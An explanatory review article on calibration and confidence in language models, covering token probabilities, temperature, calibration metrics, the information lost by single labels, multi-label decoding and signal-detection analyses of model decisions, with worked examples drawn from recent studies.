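# Confidence and calibration in language models: stated confidence, token probabilities and what a single label hides

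## What do labels, probabilities and calibration mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers build one by adjusting a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. They then usually train it further, on instructions and human preferences, so that it works as an assistant, a stage called post-training. People use the resulting model to write essays and to sort things into categories, such as whether a comment is abusive, whether the evidence supports or refutes a claim, or how good an essay is from 1 to 10. The single category the model outputs ("yes", "refuted", 7) is the label.

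A language model assigns a probability to each label it could give, and this set of probabilities is called the label distribution. Someone who sees only the word "yes" cannot tell whether "yes" had 51% of the probability or 99.9%. The model will also state its confidence as a number if asked, but that number may not match the label distribution or how often the model is right.

The study of how well such numbers match the facts is the study of calibration. It is older than language models and owes much to weather forecasting. Among the people who build language models it remains a specialist's concern: Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the public reports on nine model releases, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among them, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measurement of calibration.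 (They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey, and name the report on GPT-4 as an earlier exception.)

### From scores to a label

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed and typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the network condenses all the preceding text into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and compares it with a learned vector w for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, or logit: z = w·h + b, where b is a constant for that token.

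*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support system with a vocabulary of four tokens and a two-entry hidden vector, (1.0, 0.5). The token for looking up the order has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The tokens for escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

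These scores are not yet probabilities, since one of them is negative and they do not add up to one. The softmax function converts them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is a setting called the temperature, which we take to be 1 for now. In the toy case, exp(2.5) is about 12.2 and the four exponentials sum to about 19.1, so the look-up token has a probability of 0.637. Because each exponential is divided by the sum, each probability depends on all the scores, and a token's probability can fall just because another token's score rose.

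With that distribution the network's work for the step is over. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts the calculation again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the toy system would escalate the case about one time in five. Temperature changes the odds of that draw, as Hydari and Iqbal's figures show:

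| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token and a high one spreads it out, but the order of the tokens never changes. Greedy decoding therefore gives the same first token at every temperature, while the share of samples that agree with it falls from 87% to 45%. How often a model repeats itself is partly a fact about a setting that somebody chose. (The formula cannot take T = 0; software that offers a temperature of zero simply switches to greedy decoding or something close to it.)

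*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no temperature above zero removes the improbable tokens. Practitioners therefore usually add a cut-off. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold. The paper also notes that greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token, not of the whole answer. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while another opening token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, although the other sequence has probability 0.36.

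This last difficulty disappears when a label fits in one token. We can take the probabilities of the allowed labels and rescale them to sum to one, which gives the label distribution. Greedy decoding outputs only the most probable label, so many different distributions produce the same label.

### Three kinds of confidence

Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Multiplying them gives a score for the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 here, to avoid penalising longer answers.

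Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is the number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is.

Sampled confidence is the share of repeated samples that agree on an answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that this measure is coarse. Its precision depends on the number of samples, so ten samples can only yield multiples of 0.1.

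The three can differ for the same answer, and studies that compare them disagree about which is best, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes.

### What a model will write and what is true

The softmax gives the probability that the model will produce a certain token, which on the face of it is a fact about the model, not the world. So we need an argument, at least for token confidence, to treat the number as the probability that the answer is right.

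A token probability can accurately predict what a model will write and still be a poor estimate of the event the model is writing about. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin and respond only with the result, five times with plain wording and five times with the words "fair coin". Both models produced "heads" all ten times, with average token probabilities of 0.998 or higher, although a fair coin lands heads only half the time. When told to roll a six-sided die, both produced a 4 every time. GPT-4.1 gave the 4 a probability of 0.96 under the plain wording, compared with 0.167 for a fair die. The test was small (ten prompts, five runs of each wording) and the models date from 2025, but the results are enough to show that the two probabilities can differ.

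Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that we shouldn't expect a model's token probabilities to match the probabilities of events. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that purely imitates text will give "heads" the share it has in written reports of coin tosses, which depends on what people bother to write down. (Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers mention the colour only when it is unusual.) A model trained to give correct answers should instead put all the probability on "heads", because guessing heads every time is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on 60% of occasions is right only 52% of the time. Neither model puts 0.6 on the token, except by accident. Wagner and Abend conclude that a model has to write out the 0.6 in its answer if a user wants it, and that much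 of what the literature reports as overconfidence in token probabilities is a category error.

It follows from the argument that the probability of an answer need not match the probability that it is right, but whether the two match in practice is an empirical question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models without post-training are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which would be a strange coincidence if the two probabilities were unrelated. Wagner and Abend claim that stated confidence is at least meant to express the probability that the answer is right, though they grant that the probabilities models write out are often poorly calibrated.

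Philosophers have met the same gap when asking whether a language model has credences, or degrees of belief. The simplest proposal equates a model's credence in a proposition with the probability of the token "yes" when the prompt asks whether the proposition holds. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) finds this implausible because other tokens express agreement just as well, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the answers that amount to assent. This accounts for differences in wording but leaves open whether assent reports a degree of belief or is only the best guess.

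### Ignorance and disagreement

When a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, it may lack a fact that would settle the question, such as an obscure footballer's birth year. Or there may be no such fact, because informed people disagree, as they do about whether a borderline joke is offensive. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more data could reduce it, and the second aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the case itself. Looking things up helps only with the first kind.

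The probabilities do not show which kind of uncertainty is present. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an image classifier whose only classes are cat and dog. A photograph that shows one of each gets 0.5 and 0.5. The network may have detected both animals clearly, but softmax forces the two numbers to sum to one, so the result looks like indecision. A photograph of a cactus might get 0.15 for cat and 0.85 for dog, which looks like fairly high confidence that it shows a dog.

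*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that the measured uncertainty of a language model's correct responses rises when a question has several valid answers. When a question is ambiguous, a model often answers one arbitrary interpretation, so the measured uncertainty is lower than it is for wrong answers. A reader who took high uncertainty as a warning would distrust good answers in the first case and miss the ambiguity in the second.

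Standard measures of calibration can also mislead when people disagree about the right label, as Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They then imagined an oracle that outputs the exact shares of the human votes. If 60 of the 100 people chose "follows", the oracle gives "follows" a probability of 0.6. Standard practice treats the majority's choice as the correct answer, so the oracle is always right, and on this pair its confidence is 0.4 below its accuracy. Across the dataset, the oracle's calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier of the period. Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model's probabilities with the full distribution of human votes.

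Wagner and Abend object that this confuses the share of people who hold a view with the probability that the view is right. If a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, the chance that it is flat is not a tenth. The objection is sound wherever there is a fact independent of the votes. It is much weaker where the label only records how people judge something, such as tone or offensiveness, because the distribution of judgements is then most of what there is to know. Content moderation is one such case. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compares a moderation model's confidence with the fraction of human raters who chose a label. The two matched poorly, and recalibration only partly fixed this. The spread of the model's answers to several related questions revealed disagreement among the raters that its confidence in a single answer did not.

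### Calibration and separation

The standard measures of calibration assume that every answer is either right or wrong. On that assumption, a confidence signal is calibrated if, of the answers that receive confidence p, a fraction p are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so you can't tell from one answer with a confidence of 0.8 whether 0.8 was the proper figure.

Separation (usually called discrimination in the literature) is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the actual values. A signal that gave 0.02 to every right answer and 0.01 to every wrong one would separate them perfectly but be very poorly calibrated.

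Three measures recur throughout the literature. Each needs only a confidence c for every answer and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number of answers n(b) in it:

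ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), has a forbidding name and a simple meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

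AUROC = P(c of right > c of wrong) + ½ × P(c of right = c of wrong)

A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

Consider a model that has answered ten questions, seven of them correctly, and three different ways of attaching confidence to those ten answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
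| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 on the right answers, 0.4 on the wrong ones | 0.26 | 0.076 | 1 |

With a constant 0.9, all the answers fall into one bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20. The Brier score is the average of seven squared errors of 0.1² and three of 0.9², or 0.25. Every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Lowering the constant to 0.7 makes confidence equal accuracy, so the ECE drops to zero. The last row has two bins. Confidence is 0.2 below the accuracy of 1 for the seven right answers and 0.4 above the accuracy of 0 for the three wrong ones, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26, the worst of the three.

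Yet only the last row helps someone who has time to check three answers out of ten, because any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.8 picks out exactly the three mistakes. The constant 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one answer from another. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier can likewise reach an ECE of zero by ignoring its input and predicting the overall class frequencies for every case. Mapping 0.8 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 would calibrate the last row, but no rescaling can make a constant score distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since any function of a constant is another constant.

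The Brier score depends on both properties, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in a decomposition published in 1973. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is a squared calibration error, resolution measures how far each bin's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for our ten answers). The constant 0.9 scores 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25, and the constant 0.7 scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. The last row has the largest squared calibration error, 0.076, but its resolution of 0.21 cancels the uncertainty, so its score is only 0.076.

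Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the bins. If all ten answers in the last row go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.68 and the accuracy is 0.7, so ECE falls from 0.26 to 0.02 even though no confidence value has changed. A single bin is an extreme choice, but someone always has to choose the number of bins. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes a smoothed version of ECE that avoids this choice.

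Researchers disagree on whether calibration or separation deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* relies on AUROC because stated confidence is often badly scaled, and a measure that depends on the scale would give a low score to a signal that ranks answers well. The choice depends largely on the use, since choosing which answers to send to a human reviewer requires only a ranking, while estimating the expected loss from acting on an answer requires a calibrated probability. Reporting ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together, as *CALIBER* (2026) does, seems safest.

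The problem also occurs with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated and sampled confidence on 842 questions put to Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but sampled confidence had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Only about 28% of the answers were right, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, stated confidence never rose above 0.50 once calibrated. Because it stayed near the average, it gave little information about individual answers, much like the constant 0.7. These are small models of an older generation, so the figures are better evidence about the measures than about current systems.

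Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from training in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They rewarded a newer model, Qwen3-8B, for well-calibrated stated confidence. ECE fell as intended, which would have looked like success to a developer tracking only ECE. But AUROC did not improve, because the training had mostly moved probability among a few favoured values until the average was right.

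## What does a single label leave out?

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all need a confidence value for every answer. Yet researchers who use language models to sort texts often keep only the label, as Wang and Li note in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

Anyone who has the label distribution can find the label by taking the largest probability, but the label alone isn't enough to work out the distribution. In a yes-or-no task, "yes" implies only that P(yes) was at least 0.5, and with ten labels the most likely one may have had a probability barely above 0.1. The label therefore carries less information than the distribution, unless each label always comes with the same distribution, for instance if P(yes) is 0.8 for every "yes" and 0.2 for every "no".

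Suppose a model checks three comments for abuse and gives "yes" probabilities of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.99. The first comment gets the label "no" and the other two get "yes", even though the second comment's probability is only 0.02 from the first's and 0.48 from the third's. Two cases with the same label can therefore have very different probabilities.

Entropy puts a number on how undecided a distribution is:

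H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The comment at 0.51 has an entropy of about 1.00 bits and the comment at 0.99 has about 0.08, so the same "yes" covers a near coin toss and a near certainty. (Entropy is no substitute for the distribution either. It is the same for 0.49 and 0.51, so it doesn't show which label is ahead.)

Leaving out the probabilities can distort totals when someone counts labels. Suppose a model gives a hundred comments a 0.51 probability of being abusive and another hundred a probability of 0.99. All 200 are labelled abusive, but their probabilities sum to 150. If the probabilities are calibrated, 150 is the better estimate and the label count is a third too high.

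*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that minor changes to a prompt's text or layout alter the probabilities and can flip the label of a borderline case. Someone who sees only the labels would take this for a large change, although the probabilities have hardly shifted.

### How labels collapse

When different distributions are reduced to the same label, we can call it "label collapse", though this is not an established term. The simplest cause, and the easiest to avoid, is storing only the top label instead of all the probabilities. Human judgments often lose their spread in the same way, when only the majority's choice is kept. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training models on the distribution of annotators' votes instead.

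Sometimes the set of labels is too coarse. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, merged the 27 emotions of one dataset into seven groups to save computation, so that amusement, excitement and love all became "joy". A joke and a love letter could then both get a probability of 0.9 for "joy". If the only labels are "yes" and "no", a half-true claim might get 0.5 for each. Storing the probabilities won't solve this problem, but adding a label such as "partly true" might.

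A model's distribution may already be concentrated on one label before anyone discards the other probabilities. Wang and Li asked three models for probabilities on the same 2,974 online comments. GPT-5.6 Luna gave one label at least 0.95 for 88% of the comments, Qwen3-32B did so for 52%, and Claude Sonnet 5 for only 6%. Luna's probabilities look much like its labels, although small differences may still matter, since going from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the alternatives one-tenth as probable. Written reasoning before the answer can also concentrate a distribution.

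### Are the discarded probabilities useful?

The information that a single label discards might be noise. Wang and Li tested this by comparing two versions of the same model output. The soft version keeps all the probabilities, and the hard version replaces them with 1 for the top label and 0 for the others.

They used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, on three social-science datasets:

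- 3,575 sentences from news articles. Five people had judged each one as factual, mixed or an expression of the writer's opinion.
- The 2,974 comments already mentioned, which come from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Between one and five people had judged whether each was hate speech (yes, no or unclear).
- 4,271 news stories about crowd events in the United States, each with one archived label: protest, rally, demonstration or march.

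The models wrote out their probabilities as numbers, so the results concern stated probabilities and may not hold for probabilities read from tokens.

In the most direct test, which used the news sentences, Wang and Li compared sentences that a model had given the same label and checked whether a higher probability went with a larger share of human votes for that label. It generally did for "factual" and "writer's opinion" in all three models, but they found no comparable trend for "mixed". Keeping only the label therefore discards information about human judgments, though not for every label.

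They also measured how far each version was from the distribution of human votes, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages how far two distributions lie from their midpoint and is zero when they are identical. The soft version was closer to the votes in all six comparisons, which exclude the crowd events because those have only one human label each. This result is weaker evidence than the trend within a label. People often split their votes, and a hard label can never match a split, so even a crude softening of every label to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 might have reduced the divergence.

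In their main test, Wang and Li measured the error in estimates that researchers calculate from labels, compared with estimates from the full set of human labels. For example, a political scientist might label news sentences to find out whether left-leaning outlets publish more opinion than centrist ones, then use a regression to estimate the difference in percentage points.

When a model's output simply replaced human labels, using its probabilities gave a lower error than using its single labels in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-32B's probabilities did worse than its labels on all three datasets. On the news sentences, the error was 16.8 points with probabilities and 12.3 with labels.

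Wang and Li then corrected the output with human labels for a small random sample of texts. Let g be the model's value for a text, Y the human label (1 or 0) and π the probability that the text is in the sample. The corrected value is

g + (Y − g) / π

for texts in the sample, and g for all others. Suppose the sample contains one text in ten, and human judges consider our comment at 0.49 abusive, so Y is 1. The soft version gives 0.49 + 0.51/0.1 = 5.59 if the comment is in the sample and 0.49 if it isn't, which averages to 1 over many samples. The hard version, with g = 0, gives 10 or 0, which also averages to 1. Any value of g would be right on average, but a value closer to Y varies less from sample to sample.

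Hard labels do better when they match the human label, since the gap is then zero. But if human judges consider half of all borderline comments abusive, the average squared gap on those comments is about 0.5 for hard labels and about 0.25 for probabilities near 0.5.

After correction, the soft version had the lower error in all nine comparisons. Wang and Li tried two forms of correction. When they used the model's output directly as g, soft inputs reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% compared with hard ones. The reduction was 0.6% to 4.1% when they fitted a linear model to the sampled human labels and used its predictions as g. The table shows the errors for this fitted correction alongside the divergences.

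| Dataset | Model | Divergence from votes (soft / hard) | Regression error in points (soft / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 / 0.294 | 10.73 / 11.18 |
| News sentences | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 / 0.259 | 10.42 / 10.82 |
| News sentences | Qwen3-32B | 0.162 / 0.303 | 11.30 / 11.51 |
| Online comments | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.268 / 0.293 | 4.81 / 4.86 |
| Online comments | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.178 / 0.232 | 4.66 / 4.81 |
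| Online comments | Qwen3-32B | 0.280 / 0.332 | 4.78 / 4.81 |
| Crowd events | GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 4.12 / 4.26 |
| Crowd events | Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 4.09 / 4.26 |
| Crowd events | Qwen3-32B | – | 4.30 / 4.40 |

The smaller reductions better indicate how much useful information the labels had lost. In a simulation, Wang and Li replaced each hard label with 0.70 for the top label and 0.15 for each of the other two, which adds no information. This did not change the error with the fitted correction but lowered it by about 14% with the direct correction, so softening alone may account for much of the larger gains.

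The practical benefit of soft inputs is modest. In comparisons with small human samples, they needed 6% to 12% fewer human judgments than hard labels to reach the same error on the news sentences, 7% to 11% fewer on the crowd events, and between 0% and 6% fewer on the comments. With fewer than 150 human-labelled comments, Luna's soft version did slightly worse than its hard one. Correcting with a small human sample also adds noise. On the crowd events, the fitted correction raised the error of every model's soft version.

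None of these gains requires calibrated probabilities. Qwen3-32B's probabilities were worse than its labels as direct substitutes for human judgments, but they still helped once human labels could correct them. The choice of scale also matters. Wang and Li replaced the probabilities for the comments with logarithms of their ratios, which spread out values near 0 and 1. This reduced the error by 4.2% for Luna, whose probabilities were the most concentrated, but slightly increased it for the other two models.

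### When several labels apply

A tweet can be both angry and sad, but a softmax over emotions can't give both labels a probability near 1. Models usually handle this by writing a list of labels. Each label then has its own distribution, which depends on the labels before it.

Ma and colleagues examined these distributions in two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The models had to identify emotions in tweets and other short texts, the moral values expressed in a text, and the objects in a set of boxes after a series of moves. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. Each time a model began a new label, the researchers read the probability of each possible label from its first token.

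At each step, the model usually gave nearly all the probability to one label and very little to the others, even those it was about to write. Before writing "anger, sadness", it might give "anger" a probability near 1 and "sadness" almost nothing. Once "anger" was in the text, the probability of "sadness" would rise to nearly 1. A reader who saw only the first distribution would wrongly conclude that the model had ruled out sadness.

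The second-ranked label was also a poor predictor of the next label. On the tweets, the model wrote a different label next in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. In 78% to 90% of those cases, the second-ranked label never appeared at all, even though the model wrote at least one more label. Larger models and models with further training concentrated the probability more strongly, though the larger ones ranked the remaining labels somewhat better. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5. Both model families date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

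Ma and colleagues conclude that the models classify one label at a time, and that no single step shows their confidence in all the labels. They tested this further by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the model's list from its hidden vector at the first label. They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and false alarms. For the post-trained 70-billion-parameter model, the score on one emotion dataset fell from 0.86 for the whole list to 0.44 for labels after the first. On the tweets, where several labels are common, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.76. The hidden vector contained much information about later labels in the tweets, and the larger drop on the other dataset may partly reflect a shortage of later labels to learn from.

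The order of the list may also explain the near-certain first label. The prompts listed the labels alphabetically, and 96% of the smaller models' predictions followed that order. When Ma and colleagues reversed the list, 72% followed the reversed order. A probability near 1 for "anger" may therefore reflect its place at the top of the list, and be only weak evidence that it fits the tweet better than "sadness" does.

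One remedy is to take the highest probability that each label reaches at any step. For the post-trained 70-billion-parameter model, these probabilities were closer than the list alone to the shares of human annotators who chose each label. On the moral-values task, the total gap across the labels fell from 1.07 to 0.92. Asking a separate question about each label did about as well on some measures, but it takes extra computation, which this method does not. BERT, a much older and smaller kind of language model that Ma and colleagues trained for the task, had a smaller gap of 0.43.

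The highest probability a label gets on a single path can still be too low, because the label may also appear in lists that the model could have written but didn't. Suppose a safety model has a 60% chance of listing "violence" first and a 40% chance of listing "hate" first, and adds "hate" after "violence" half the time. The probability that "hate" appears somewhere is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, but its probability never exceeds 0.5 on the path that starts with "violence". Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, estimated this total by following many possible outputs and dropping very improbable ones. They tested the method on LLaMA Guard 3, which lists the safety categories a text violates. Compared with using each label's probability where it was written, the method raised the AUROC for separating texts in a category from other texts from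 0.78 to 0.91 on synthetic texts, and from 0.64 to 0.81 on an existing benchmark. But exploring so many outputs takes time.

To avoid lists, *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) gives each label its own special token and suggests training the model to spread its probability over all the labels that apply, so that one step is enough. The paper doesn't specify how to divide the probability or where to set the cut-off for accepting a label. The probabilities would still have to sum to one, so if three labels certainly applied and shared the probability equally, each would get only 0.33. That share would have to be rescaled before anyone could read it as the probability that the label applies.

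## Why can two cases share a label and still differ in probability?

Suppose a bank asks a model whether to approve two loan applications that are identical except for the applicants' ages, 30 and 70. The model answers "yes" to both. Age may have made no difference, or it may have lowered the probability of "yes" for the older applicant, but not by enough to change the label.

### How a gap disappears from the labels

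The odds of "yes" are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Taking the natural logarithm gives the log-odds:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5, positive when "yes" is more likely than "no", and have no upper or lower limit. If we consider only the tokens "yes" and "no", the softmax at a temperature of 1 makes the log-odds equal to z(yes) − z(no), the difference between their raw scores. Adding 1 to the score of "yes" therefore adds 1 to the log-odds, whether the probability was 0.5 or 0.99.

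Suppose the younger applicant has log-odds of b + d/2 and the older one has log-odds of b − d/2, so b is their average and d, which we take to be positive, is the gap between them. The model's label is "yes" when the log-odds are above zero, so the labels differ only when b + d/2 is above zero and b − d/2 is below it, which means |b| is smaller than d/2.

If both applicants had higher incomes, or if the bank told the model to be generous, b would rise. Once b exceeds d/2, both applicants get a "yes", even if d has not changed. The table shows this for d = 1.

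| b | P(yes), younger | P(yes), older | Labels | "No" answers per 1,000 samples (younger / older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | yes / no | 378 / 622 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.82 | yes / yes | 76 / 182 |
| 4 | 0.989 | 0.971 | yes / yes | 11 / 29 |

At b = 4 the probabilities differ by less than two percentage points, but the younger applicant's odds of a "yes" are still about 2.7 times the older applicant's, the same ratio as at b = 0. A bank that sampled its answers from the model would turn the older applicant down nearly three times as often as the younger one. We can call a difference that remains when both cases receive the same label a residual asymmetry.

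A fixed gap in log-odds produces a smaller gap in probability as the probabilities approach 1, because neither can exceed 1. If two cases have probabilities near p and their log-odds differ by a small amount d, their probabilities differ by roughly d × p × (1 − p). That is 0.25d when p is 0.5 and about 0.02d when p is 0.98. Researchers who want to compare gaps at different levels of confidence therefore often use log-odds.

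Whether the remaining asymmetry matters depends on how the bank uses the model. With greedy decoding, neither applicant is ever refused. Sampling at a higher temperature would widen the gap in refusals, because temperature divides both b and d. At a temperature of 2, the last row would become 95 and 148 refusals per 1,000. If the bank later told the model to be stricter and b fell back to zero, the labels would differ again, even though the model's treatment of age had not changed.

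The bank could easily miss the gap in a quick check. If it sampled ten answers for each of the two applications at b = 4, all twenty would be "yes" about two-thirds of the time.

### Does the gap really stay fixed?

The algebra shows that d can stay the same when b changes. But a new instruction or further training might change both, so only an experiment can show whether d stays the same in practice.

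Psychologists have long separated the two quantities in signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. Sensitivity, or how well the observer tells signal from noise, corresponds roughly to d. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before saying "yes". It corresponds to b with its sign reversed, since an observer who needs less evidence says "yes" more often.

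*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the theory to refusals. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where d′ is the sensitivity, c is the criterion, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 20% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of 2.12. The developer then writes a stricter system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, and the shares rise to 98% and 47%. The model looks far more cautious, but d′ is 2.13, almost the same as before. Only the criterion has moved, from −0.22 to −0.99. These figures are invented, but the paper's finding, as its title indicates, is that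 system prompts mostly have this kind of effect.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tested the assumption directly and reports that attempts to change a model's response bias mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity approximately unchanged. One manipulation was to tell the model what share of the texts belonged to a certain class. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds before reading any text rise from 1:4 to 4:1, and an ideal observer's log-odds should rise by log 16, or 2.77, for every text, which would be a change in b alone. Real models did not shift by this amount. With one wording, models without post-training shifted by only 0.16 to 1.35, while the post-trained versions of two of them shifted by more than 2.77.

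In the same study, the log-odds of texts within a single class had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the models without post-training and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. Post-training stretched the whole scale, which complicates comparisons between models, because a d of 1 may be a large gap in log-odds in one model and a small gap in another.

Research on how models learn from examples in a prompt also supports the additive picture. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), each example acts as evidence that adds to the log-odds of a concept, though later examples add less than earlier ones. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. Steering, which means adding a vector to the network's internal numbers, shifts the curve left or right, so the model needs fewer or more examples to reach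 the same probability.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, treated three models as observers in a factual test with 168,000 trials and asked whether raising the temperature works like a change of criterion. Raising it changed sensitivity as well. Dividing all the log-odds by the same number could not have altered their ranking, but temperature also changes which answers the model writes, so its confidence is about different answers.

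The criterion itself varies a great deal between models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) looked at yes-or-no decisions about whether to act and found that 18 of 21 models said "yes" less often than the decision rule warranted. Two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters fell on opposite sides, one too reluctant and the other too willing. Switching releases could thus make two labels agree or disagree without any change in how well the model tells the cases apart. (The criterion also absorbs a plain preference for one answer word.)

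On balance, d is often roughly stable when an instruction only makes "yes" more or less likely. But the evidence is indirect, because most of it concerns the average gap between two classes, such as safe and unsafe requests, rather than the gap between two matched cases.

### Scores that tie

The same thing happens when the labels are scores. Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another, for example on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose a judge gives two responses these probabilities:

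| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 7.2 |
| Response B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.8 |

Greedy decoding gives both a 7, so they tie. The mean, which weights each score by its probability, puts response A ahead.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether such differences are informative. The test used RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a less preferred response. The judge scored each response separately, without writing any reasoning first (reasoning narrows the distributions). A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. Wang, Zhang and Choi then checked how well the means of the same distributions did on the comparisons where the most likely scores tied.

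| Judge | Comparisons that tied | Mean's accuracy on the ties | Overall accuracy, most likely score | Overall accuracy, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 72% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 69% | 72.2% | 79.3% |

When responses tied, the mean matched people's preferences much more often than the roughly 50% expected if the differences between them were noise, so the probabilities contained information about which response people preferred.

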